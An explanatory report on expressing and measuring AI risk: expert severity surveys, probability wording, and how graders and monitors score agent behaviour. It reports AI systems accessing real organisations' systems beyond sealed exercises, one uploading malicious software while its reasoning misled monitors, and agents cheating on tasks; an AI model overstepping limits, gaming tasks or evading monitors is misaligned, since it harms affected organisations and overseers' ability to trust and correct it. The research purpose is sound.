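An assessor can give a probability for every severity level instead of picking one cell. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to distribute 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they rated. According to the study's MIT FutureTech website, they asked how likely each level of harm was over the next five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The experts answered again for a scenario with "pragmatic" mitigations. They rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

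These five risks have the highest average severity when no measures are added. A score of 3 means "substantial" and 4 means "severe".

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
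| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The experts rated catastrophe considerably less likely from false information than from dangerous capabilities, but a reader who saw only the average would think all five about equally serious. The intervals overlap, so the exact order is unsettled.

An average score is also hard to interpret because it treats each step on the scale as equal, whereas "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 deaths and "severe" means up to a million. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" has a mean of 3, and so does one who splits them evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic", but a government would prepare very differently for those two forecasts.

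The full distribution also shows the effect of mitigation more clearly. With pragmatic measures, mean severity fell by only about half a point for any risk, but the probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Without new measures, the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it was still at least 5% for all 24. Adding these figures together would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several risks.

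Even this format leaves out confidence. The intervals in the table show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the whole field shared a mistaken assumption, the interval could be narrow and the estimate still far off. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Averaging also hides disagreement. An average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone said 20%, or from one in which a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The real panel was somewhat split, since its members disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

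### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks that a single probability hides too much ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes two further quantities. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility comes entirely from the three sides you haven't seen.

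To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), which add up to one:

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = 1 - N, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of human extinction from it by 2100 at 25%. That figure would fit an expert with $C = 0.25$, $N = 0.75$ and no ignorance, for whom the plausibility of extinction is also 25%. It would also fit an expert with $C = 0.001$, $N = 0.003$ and ignorance of 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way and considers extinction 99.7% plausible. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which view the expert holds.

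A probabilist can reply that ordinary probability already handles ignorance. The hidden sides have between zero and three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. If each hidden side independently has a one-in-three chance of a star, the probabilities of those four cases are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, and the average chance is 1/3. Belief and plausibility give only the two ends of this range, so they leave out that the top end requires three hidden stars, which has a probability of less than 4%.

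Lohn objects that probability distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. The die is an example, because the average chance of 5/12 depends on assuming that each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not. But someone who has to act needs some assumption. A bet that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar for a star is good at 5/12 and bad at 1/3, so knowing only that the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6 isn't enough to decide whether to take it.

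Belief and plausibility have practical drawbacks too. Lohn shows that different rules for combining two experts' judgements can produce quite different results from the same inputs, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also concedes that analysts have more practice at estimating probabilities. His recommendation is modest enough for a probabilist to accept. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

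### When doubt should raise the rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. This assumes that uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating. It can if the rating represents expected harm, which is roughly how Anthropic defined the risk.

Suppose an assessor's middle estimate for the probability of a catastrophe is 0.2%, meaning that the right figure is as likely to be above this as below it. The assessor is 90% sure that it lies between 0.02% and 2%. Each end of the range differs from the middle by a factor of ten, so a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, is a natural fit. In a bell curve, the ends of a 90% interval lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, which gives the standard deviation $\sigma$ and then the mean:

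$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(2\% / 0.2\%)}{1.645} = \frac{2.303}{1.645} \approx 1.40$$

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = 0.2\% \times e^{0.98} \approx 0.53\%$$

The mean is more than twice the median because the median can be too low by much more than it can be too high. It is 1.8 percentage points too low if the right figure is ten times as large, but only 0.18 points too high if the right figure is a tenth as large. For a catastrophe of fixed size, expected harm is the mean probability multiplied by the harm, so the rating should be based on the mean, 0.53%. If the company's "very low" category ended at 0.5%, the correct rating would be "low". With the same median and a 90% interval from 0.1% to 0.4%, the mean would be about 0.22% and the rating would stay at "very low".

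The size of this effect depends heavily on the top of the distribution, where evidence is usually weakest. If the assessor widened the interval to a factor of a hundred each way, the formula would give a mean of about 10%. Most of that mean would come from impossible probabilities above 100%, so the lognormal would no longer be a sensible choice.

When a rating measures the chance of crossing a threshold, greater doubt can lower it as well as raise it. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with hiring software, using a legal rule of thumb that a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If the expected ratio is 85%, more variability makes an unfair result more likely, by over 60% in their illustration. But if the expected ratio is 75%, more variability makes an unfair result less likely, because more of the possible outcomes fall in the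 fair range.

Assessors who have already accounted for doubt in the rating should tell readers. Otherwise someone who sees "low" next to "limited confidence" may mentally raise a risk that the assessor has already raised. The IPCC scientists' answers suggest that this mistake would be common.

If a company publishes only the merged label, readers can't tell a well-measured risk of 0.53% from a middle estimate of 0.2% with a wide range around it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that classical decision theory treats two such cases alike, because only the expected probability matters. That is reasonable for a single decision that nobody can postpone, but a company can usually investigate further, and more testing could move the rating of the uncertain risk in either direction. The assessor in the example puts the chance that the right figure is above 0.53% at about one in four. If new tests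 instead narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.4%, the label would go back to "very low" even though the model hadn't changed.

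## Choosing words, numbers or both

An assessor who has separated likelihood from severity and confidence still has to decide whether to state the likelihood in words, numbers or both. For example, the assessor might write that a false test report is "unlikely" to cause an outage, that it has a 3% chance of causing one, or that it is "unlikely (3%)" to cause one. Most of the evidence on this choice again comes from intelligence analysis, climate science and medicine.

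### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, even though they had agreed on the wording.

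Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of odds. They started with eleven phrases but dropped that version because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The final table had five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Some odds, such as 15%, fell between the ranges and had no phrase. They reserved "possible" for important events that nobody could put odds on, and banned modifiers such as "serious".

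Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published by the CIA, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

### Two official scales

US intelligence analysts and IPCC authors now have official scales, called probability lexicons, that assign a numerical range to each phrase. The two scales share several phrases but give them different ranges.

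| ICD 203 phrase | Range | IPCC phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

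The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". ICD 203 gives each probability one phrase, except at the boundaries between ranges and at the far ends of the scale.

If an AI company writes that a failure killing a thousand people is "very unlikely" in the coming year, a reader used to ICD 203 would take this to mean a chance of 5% to 20%, a risk hardly anyone would accept. A climate scientist would take it to mean anything up to 10%, including one in a million. Over ten independent years with the same annual risk, the ICD 203 range would imply a 40% to 89% chance of at least one such failure, while one in a million per year would imply about one in 100,000. The "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August report is open to both readings.

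A stronger phrase would not solve the problem. ICD 203 has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, so an analyst who believes the chance is one in 10,000 would have to write "almost no chance", which overstates the probability at least a hundredfold. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in 200 and one in a billion. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) criticises the US scale for neglecting very high and very low probabilities, which can matter a great deal to decision-makers.

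### Experiments with words and ranges

An official scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, 2009) asked people to estimate the probabilities intended in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Some people saw only the probability words, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and some saw the numerical range inside the sentence. According to Mandel and Irwin (*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, 2021), putting the range in the sentence brought answers closest to the official meaning. Budescu's group later found the same advantage in a study across 24 countries and 17 languages.

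Agreement was still poor in the international study. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's best estimates fell inside the IPCC's range 27% of the time when they had a link to the table, and 40% of the time when the sentence included the range. People followed the link only about one time in eight. The overlapping ranges may partly explain this, since readers can easily take "likely" to mean 66% to 90% rather than 66% to 100%.

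Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, mostly Australian, and showed each eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. Participants gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what the writers meant by each phrase.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
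|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown when the cursor is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link or a pop-up range said or showed that they had used it. Among those who did, the average overlap was still only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. If an AI developer defines "very unlikely" in an appendix, many readers will therefore probably never see the definition.

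Nobody in that experiment saw numbers without words, so it could not show whether the words were useful. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. They described a fictional crisis involving 1,000 displaced civilians and gave an analyst's forecast of how likely it was that half of them would survive, or that half would die. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. People saw the word, the word with its range, or the range alone.

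Among the 902 people who had first seen the full NATO table, the average overlap was 40% for the word, 72% for the word with its range and 75% for the range alone. The last two figures are too close to separate statistically. (Mandel and Irwin's overlap measure is more generous than Wintle and colleagues', because it does not penalise someone for answering with a narrower range inside the official one.)

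People who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate for each was close to 50%. About 37% of them answered roughly 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. The word "half" in the forecast may have encouraged this answer, but it appeared in every format, so it doesn't explain why the formats differed.

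Numbers did well in these experiments, which is unsurprising because people who saw a range could copy it. The results show that a number usually conveys what the writer meant and a word often doesn't. They don't show whether readers then make better decisions.

### Building a scale from ordinary usage

Institutions could instead fit their scales to how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. They gave each phrase the range of probabilities that it fitted better than the neighbouring phrases did, then tested these ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fell within the new ranges, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the one used by British defence intelligence.

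They also built a climate scale from American readers' answers. It matched British and Australian readers' estimates roughly 40% to 50% of the time. The IPCC's scale matched them about a quarter of the time, even though those readers had access to the IPCC's table.

This method works well for ordinary probabilities but poorly for catastrophic risk. A scale based on common usage will be as vague as that usage, which is vaguest for the low probabilities that a safety report needs to state precisely. On the new climate scale, "very unlikely" means 0% to 15%, which is even broader than the IPCC's range. "Remote chance", which US analysts are supposed to use for 1% to 5%, meant about 23% on average to the Canadian analysts and 17% to the British ones. The Canadians could not have chosen one in 1,000 as the meaning of a phrase, because the lowest options were 0% and 10%.

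### Why one word produces different numbers

People have different numbers in mind when they read the same probability phrase. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, people read "possible" as 35% on average, "likely" as 59% and "very likely" as 79%. The averages are in a sensible order, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Wintle and colleagues found more disagreement about negative phrases, which safety reports depend on heavily, than about positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Writers seldom notice the problem because, as Ho and colleagues point out, people naively assume that others understand these phrases as they do.

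*The event also affects how people read a phrase.* They tend to read it as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites experiments by Weber and Hilton (1990) and by Harris and Corner (2011) that controlled for how common the events were. In these experiments, people gave the same phrase a higher probability if the consequences were more severe.

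An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented and severe, so these effects work in opposite directions. An assessor can't correct for them by always choosing a slightly stronger or weaker word, because the net effect may differ between readers. Severity also affects how readers interpret the stated likelihood, even if the assessor reports the two separately.

*Words also imply advice.* Suppose there is a 10% chance that a coding agent will delete a customer's files. "There is a small chance that it will delete files" draws attention to the deletion and suggests making a backup, while "It is unlikely to delete files" draws attention to the files surviving and suggests going ahead. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

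Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people considered a medical treatment. Almost three times as many endorsed it when it was said to have "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was called "quite uncertain", although a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Kent had similarly warned that if analysts believed there was a 30% chance of something important, calling it "improbable" would probably sound more negative than they intended.

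Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. A prospect sounds more attractive when described by its chance of success than by its chance of failure, even though the two are equivalent. An assessor can give both by writing that the agent has a 10% chance of deleting files and a 90% chance of leaving them alone.

### Formats for probabilities below 1%

Official scales can distinguish small probabilities. European rules for medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 people, "uncommon" if it affects 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, "rare" if it affects 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000.

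Patients misread these words badly. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), a review of research on leaflets, describes a study of 120 people taking statins. On average, those told that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18%, and those given the numerical equivalent estimated 2.1%. "Rare" means at most 0.1%, so the first group's average was at least 180 times the correct figure and the second group's at least 21 times. A few very high answers can distort an average, so the typical patient may have done better. Even so, giving readers a number does not guarantee that they will absorb it.

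The review cites experiments suggesting that some readers estimate risks more accurately from *frequencies*, such as "2 in 10,000", than from percentages. In a study with 187 participants, frequencies produced more accurate estimates than words for two of four side effects and for the overall risk. A writer who uses frequencies should keep the denominator fixed, because readers can compare 20 in 10,000 with 2 in 10,000 more easily than 1 in 500 with 1 in 5,000.

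The denominator also needs a unit, such as sessions, customers or years. For a single event that may never happen, such as a catastrophe, the frequency describes a degree of belief, because there are no comparable cases to count.

*Powers of ten* suit assessors whose evidence is rough. An assessor may be able to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, but not from one of 1 in 150. They can use a scale on which each level is a tenth as likely as the one above it, as is mostly the case on the medicine scale. The notation $10^{-4}$ is compact and convenient for engineers, but a general reader will probably find "1 in 10,000" easier.

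*Comparisons* give readers something to picture. A probability of 0.2% is about the chance of tossing nine heads in a row (1 in 512), and one in a million is about the chance of tossing twenty. Coins are a better reference than plane crashes or lightning strikes, because readers already have feelings about those dangers and may not know how common they are. A comparison with another uncertain risk is less useful unless it includes a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, note that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. Anthropic's phrase "higher than for previous models" is ambiguous in the same way.

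### The case for words

Words are easier to produce than numbers and feel more natural. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words, although meteorologists have plenty of numbers. They also write that people, on average, prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

Some reasons for preferring words help the writer but not the reader. Numbers can expose errors of judgment and make it easier to hold the writer accountable. An assessor may be more comfortable with "very unlikely" because it is hard to prove wrong after the event, but a regulator has no reason to share that preference.

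The more serious argument against numbers is the earlier one about false precision, that readers may assume somebody measured them. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit worried about this when their director, Alan Barnes, had them add scores out of ten to their forecasts, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the members resisted at first but grew used to the numbers during a trial from 2004 to 2011. Barnes thought the scores made people pay more attention to the judgments and made the uncertainty more transparent.

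A wide range answers most of this objection. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" is clearly imprecise, but it still excludes 5%, which "very unlikely" may not. Words also convey imprecision no better than a range if readers substitute a precise number of their own. If an assessor can't defend any range, Kent's rule for "possible" seems right. The report should then say that nobody could estimate the probability, because "unlikely" would imply knowledge that the assessor lacks.

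Some readers struggle with numbers. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people with weaker numerical skills agreed less with the official scale. But the same skills predicted agreement in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, where every format contained words, so replacing numbers with words would not help these readers. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, about 11% of the people who saw only words gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates, give or take a point, compared with 0.3% in each of the other formats. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people can't translate a probability word into a number at all.

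### How language models read probability words

An assessor may have a language model draft a risk report, summarise it or check it for errors. The model may interpret and use probability words differently from people.

In *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), GPT-4's probability estimates for 23 phrases were about as close to people's as people's were to one another. Petridis and colleagues later tested 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, on eleven words and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

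That bias can make a safety report written by a model falsely reassuring. If the model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, they will underestimate the risk, even if the model's estimate was perfect.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number between 0 and 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 percentage points on average. The worst model, Llama3-8B, was off by 27.7, more than the 25 points it would have averaged by always answering 50. An error of 4.5 points is small in the middle of the scale, but it could turn a 0.1% chance of catastrophe into nearly 5%.

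A model's beliefs can also affect how it interprets probability phrases. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier research by Belem and others found that models assign a higher probability to a phrase when it accompanies a statement they believe. People do this too, but much less. A model reviewing a risk report might therefore assign a higher probability to "it is likely that the safeguards will hold" if it already believes they will.

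*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models, most of them small, put numbers into words. The models were given sets of simulated predictions on topics such as floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. For each set, they had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models usually repeated their choices when given the same input, but the order of the phrases often did not match the order of the numbers. They did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood, and the topic alone could change their performance. Supplying the correct summary statistics made them less sensitive to the topic but did not fix their choice of words.

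The words a model uses to express confidence in its own answers also need translating into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty, then checked whether those numbers predicted when a model's answers were correct. The numbers predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but often worse than other measures of the model's uncertainty. Predictions improved when the researchers instead based each expression's number on how often that model had been right when using it. An assessor could do this for a model that grades thousands of logs whose correct grades are known, but not for a model's opinion about a catastrophe that has never happened.

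These studies used short prompts and probabilities mostly well above 1%, and newer models may do better. Still, as an easy precaution, if the assessor starts with a number, the model should copy it into the report unchanged, and nobody should ask a model to infer a number from someone else's "unlikely".

### What the evidence favours

The evidence strongly favours putting a number in the sentence that makes the claim. This worked better than words alone with three official scales, in many languages, and among people who had just read the definitions. Whether to keep the word as well is less clear. Ho and colleagues recommend using both when the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone, because this suits different readers and still allows precision. Mandel and Irwin found that the word added nothing, and cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk of side effects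 far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the figure. For small probabilities, where words inflate estimates the most, the number alone looks safer.

If an organisation's template requires a word, the assessor should put the number next to it and make clear what the number describes. In "very unlikely (5–20%)", the range is only the standard definition of the phrase, but a reader could easily mistake it for the assessor's own estimate. It is better to give the assessor's own range and state both ends. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people read "0–33%" more accurately than "<33%".

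The previous section's assessor put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% and was 90% sure it was between 0.02% and 2%. "Very unlikely" would convey little of this. The assessor could instead write that the chance is about 20 in 10,000 over the next year, with a 90% probability that the right figure is between 2 and 200 in 10,000.

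## Grading observed behaviour when graders disagree and samples are small

The 3% in the invented trial came from six cases in 200 sessions. To count them, someone had to read each log and decide whether the agent's report was false and how much that mattered, and two careful readers can disagree. Even if they agree on every case, a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

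### From a log to a grade

Graders usually work from a rubric, a written scale that describes each level. Reward Hacking in the Wild uses four levels to grade 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, which it collected for *Your AIs don't do what you want*. "Negligible" means no real damage, "minor" a recoverable loss, "significant" a real cost to recover, and "severe" irreversible or critical harm. A language model assigned the grades and rated 3.4% of the reports severe. Suppose an agent deletes a database and its owner spends a day restoring it from a backup. The case fits "minor" because the loss was recoverable, but it also fits "significant" because recovery took a day's work.

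Anchored examples, such as the documentation fix and the login code in Transluce's rubric, help with such cases because graders can ask which example a new case resembles more.

At least two people should grade the same cases without seeing each other's answers. For *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), one person extracted facts about AI incidents and evaluations. The researchers then repeated the key parts blind for every incident and a sample of the evaluations, and tightened the written instructions where the two versions disagreed. Such revisions improve a rubric but also inflate agreement on the cases used to make them, so the assessor should measure agreement again on new cases.

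A grade can also change because someone studies the record for longer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet. The company first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly. It then called the incidents serious and wrote that it should not have used Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

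### Measuring agreement

Suppose a longer trial of the invented agent produces 50 false test reports, and two people grade each one. The graders use only the three lowest levels of the scale.

| | B: negligible | B: minor | B: substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negligible | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A: minor | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| A: substantial | 0 | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 cases, or 76%. Some of that is luck. Both graders call 60% of the cases minor and put 20% in each of the other two levels, so if they handed out grades at random in those proportions they would still agree on 44% of cases ($0.2^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.2^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

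$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.57$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Plain kappa treats a dispute between "negligible" and "minor" as no better than one between "negligible" and "catastrophic". *Weighted kappa* takes the order of the levels into account by comparing how far apart the grades are, on average, with how far apart they would be by chance. In the example, 12 cases differ by one level, so the observed average distance is 0.24. Random grading would give 0.64:

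$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.64} \approx 0.63$$

Many researchers square the distances, which would give 0.70 on the same grades, so anyone publishing a figure needs to state the weights used. *Krippendorff's alpha* also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it works for any number of graders and can handle missing grades.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every case gets the same grade. Two graders who each pick "minor" at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar result, in which one model's safety labels matched other judges' 84.6% of the time but had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.02. An assessor who published only the 84.6% would make the grading look far better than it was.

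Kappa can also be misleadingly low when the cases hardly vary. The table of grades shows which problem is present and takes up very little space.

### How well graders agree

Security teams have long graded severity by rubric. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to set questions about a software flaw into a score, and different evaluators are supposed to reach the same one. In a survey for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of evaluators found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% thought it useful. Inconsistent scores can still be useful because a team often needs only to know which flaw to fix first, and rough scores may put the flaws in a sensible order. However, a flaw that is scored too low may stay unpatched for too long. The 85% figure reflects evaluators' opinions, so it doesn't show how far apart two scores for the same flaw usually are.

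Language models now do much of the grading of AI behaviour, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of logs. On simple questions, they can agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable patterns in AI responses, kappa for yes-or-no labels was 0.71 between a model and human annotators, and 0.76 among the annotators themselves. Results vary by model and by question. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

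There is less evidence that models can grade how bad something was. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a model to score harm in mental health conversations from 1 to 5, but checked it against people only on whether the score was at least 2. The model agreed with them 78% to 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39. The kappa may be low partly because harmful conversations dominated the sample. The check did not test whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5.

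*Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public service scenarios, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a model and human raters on misalignment and 0.64 on the type of risk. The researchers had revised their categories using the same sample, and they warn that the figures do not measure agreement on new cases.

*Colosseum* (2026) had three people and a model score 36 transcripts for collusion between agents, using a simple, a medium and a complex rubric. It left out each person in turn and compared that person's scores and the model's with the consensus of the other two people, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order. With the medium rubric, people averaged 0.66 and the model 0.42. With the complex rubric, the model did slightly better than people, at 0.57 against 0.53. Whether a model can replace a human grader therefore seems to depend on the rubric, though 36 transcripts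 are too few to be sure.

Automated auditing tools go further and let models create the evidence as well. In Petri, a widely used one, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment, and a judge model scores how the tested model behaves from 1 to 10. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had three judge models score the same transcripts and found moderate agreement, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 depending on the behaviour. (Their alpha for how realistic the scenarios were was at most 0.15, apparently because nearly all the scores fell in a narrow band.)

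The set-up mattered much more than the choice of judge, and agreement among judges would not have revealed its effect. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor records of the tested model's performance on a related benchmark, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 for one pair of models. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that increase. For another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

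### Known biases of model graders

Models tend to overrate their own work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), a submission scored about 9 percentage points higher when the model that wrote it did the grading. When a grader scored the same submission three times, the scores were identical only 12% of the time, although they differed by less than 4 points on average. These were data science projects, so the size of these effects may not carry over to safety. An assessor can avoid self-grading bias by using a grader from a different developer.

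Models also refuse to grade some transcripts, and they refuse some topics more than others. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. If an assessor drops the ungraded transcripts, the average leaves out the most dangerous material.

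A model's written reasoning can also mislead the grader. When Anthropic used its own incidents to test monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic puts most trust in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too harsh or too lenient will often be so in both. It advises more caution with absolute rates from a single grader.

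### Intervals for a measured rate

Even with perfect grading, a small sample leaves doubt about the rate. If sessions are independent, the number of false reports follows a binomial distribution, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the invented trial, $\hat p = 0.03$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. "95% confidence" means that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. A developer who runs 100 sessions therefore has between a 75% and a 99.9% chance of getting at least one false report.

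Finding no cases at all doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in 300 runs, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%. If none of the 200 invented sessions contained a "severe" false report, the rate of severe ones could still be as high as 1.5% per session. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean sessions, so tests of ordinary size can't show that a behaviour is as rare as catastrophic risks require.

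### Many runs of few scenarios

These formulas assume independent runs, but runs in AI evaluations are often not independent. One example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

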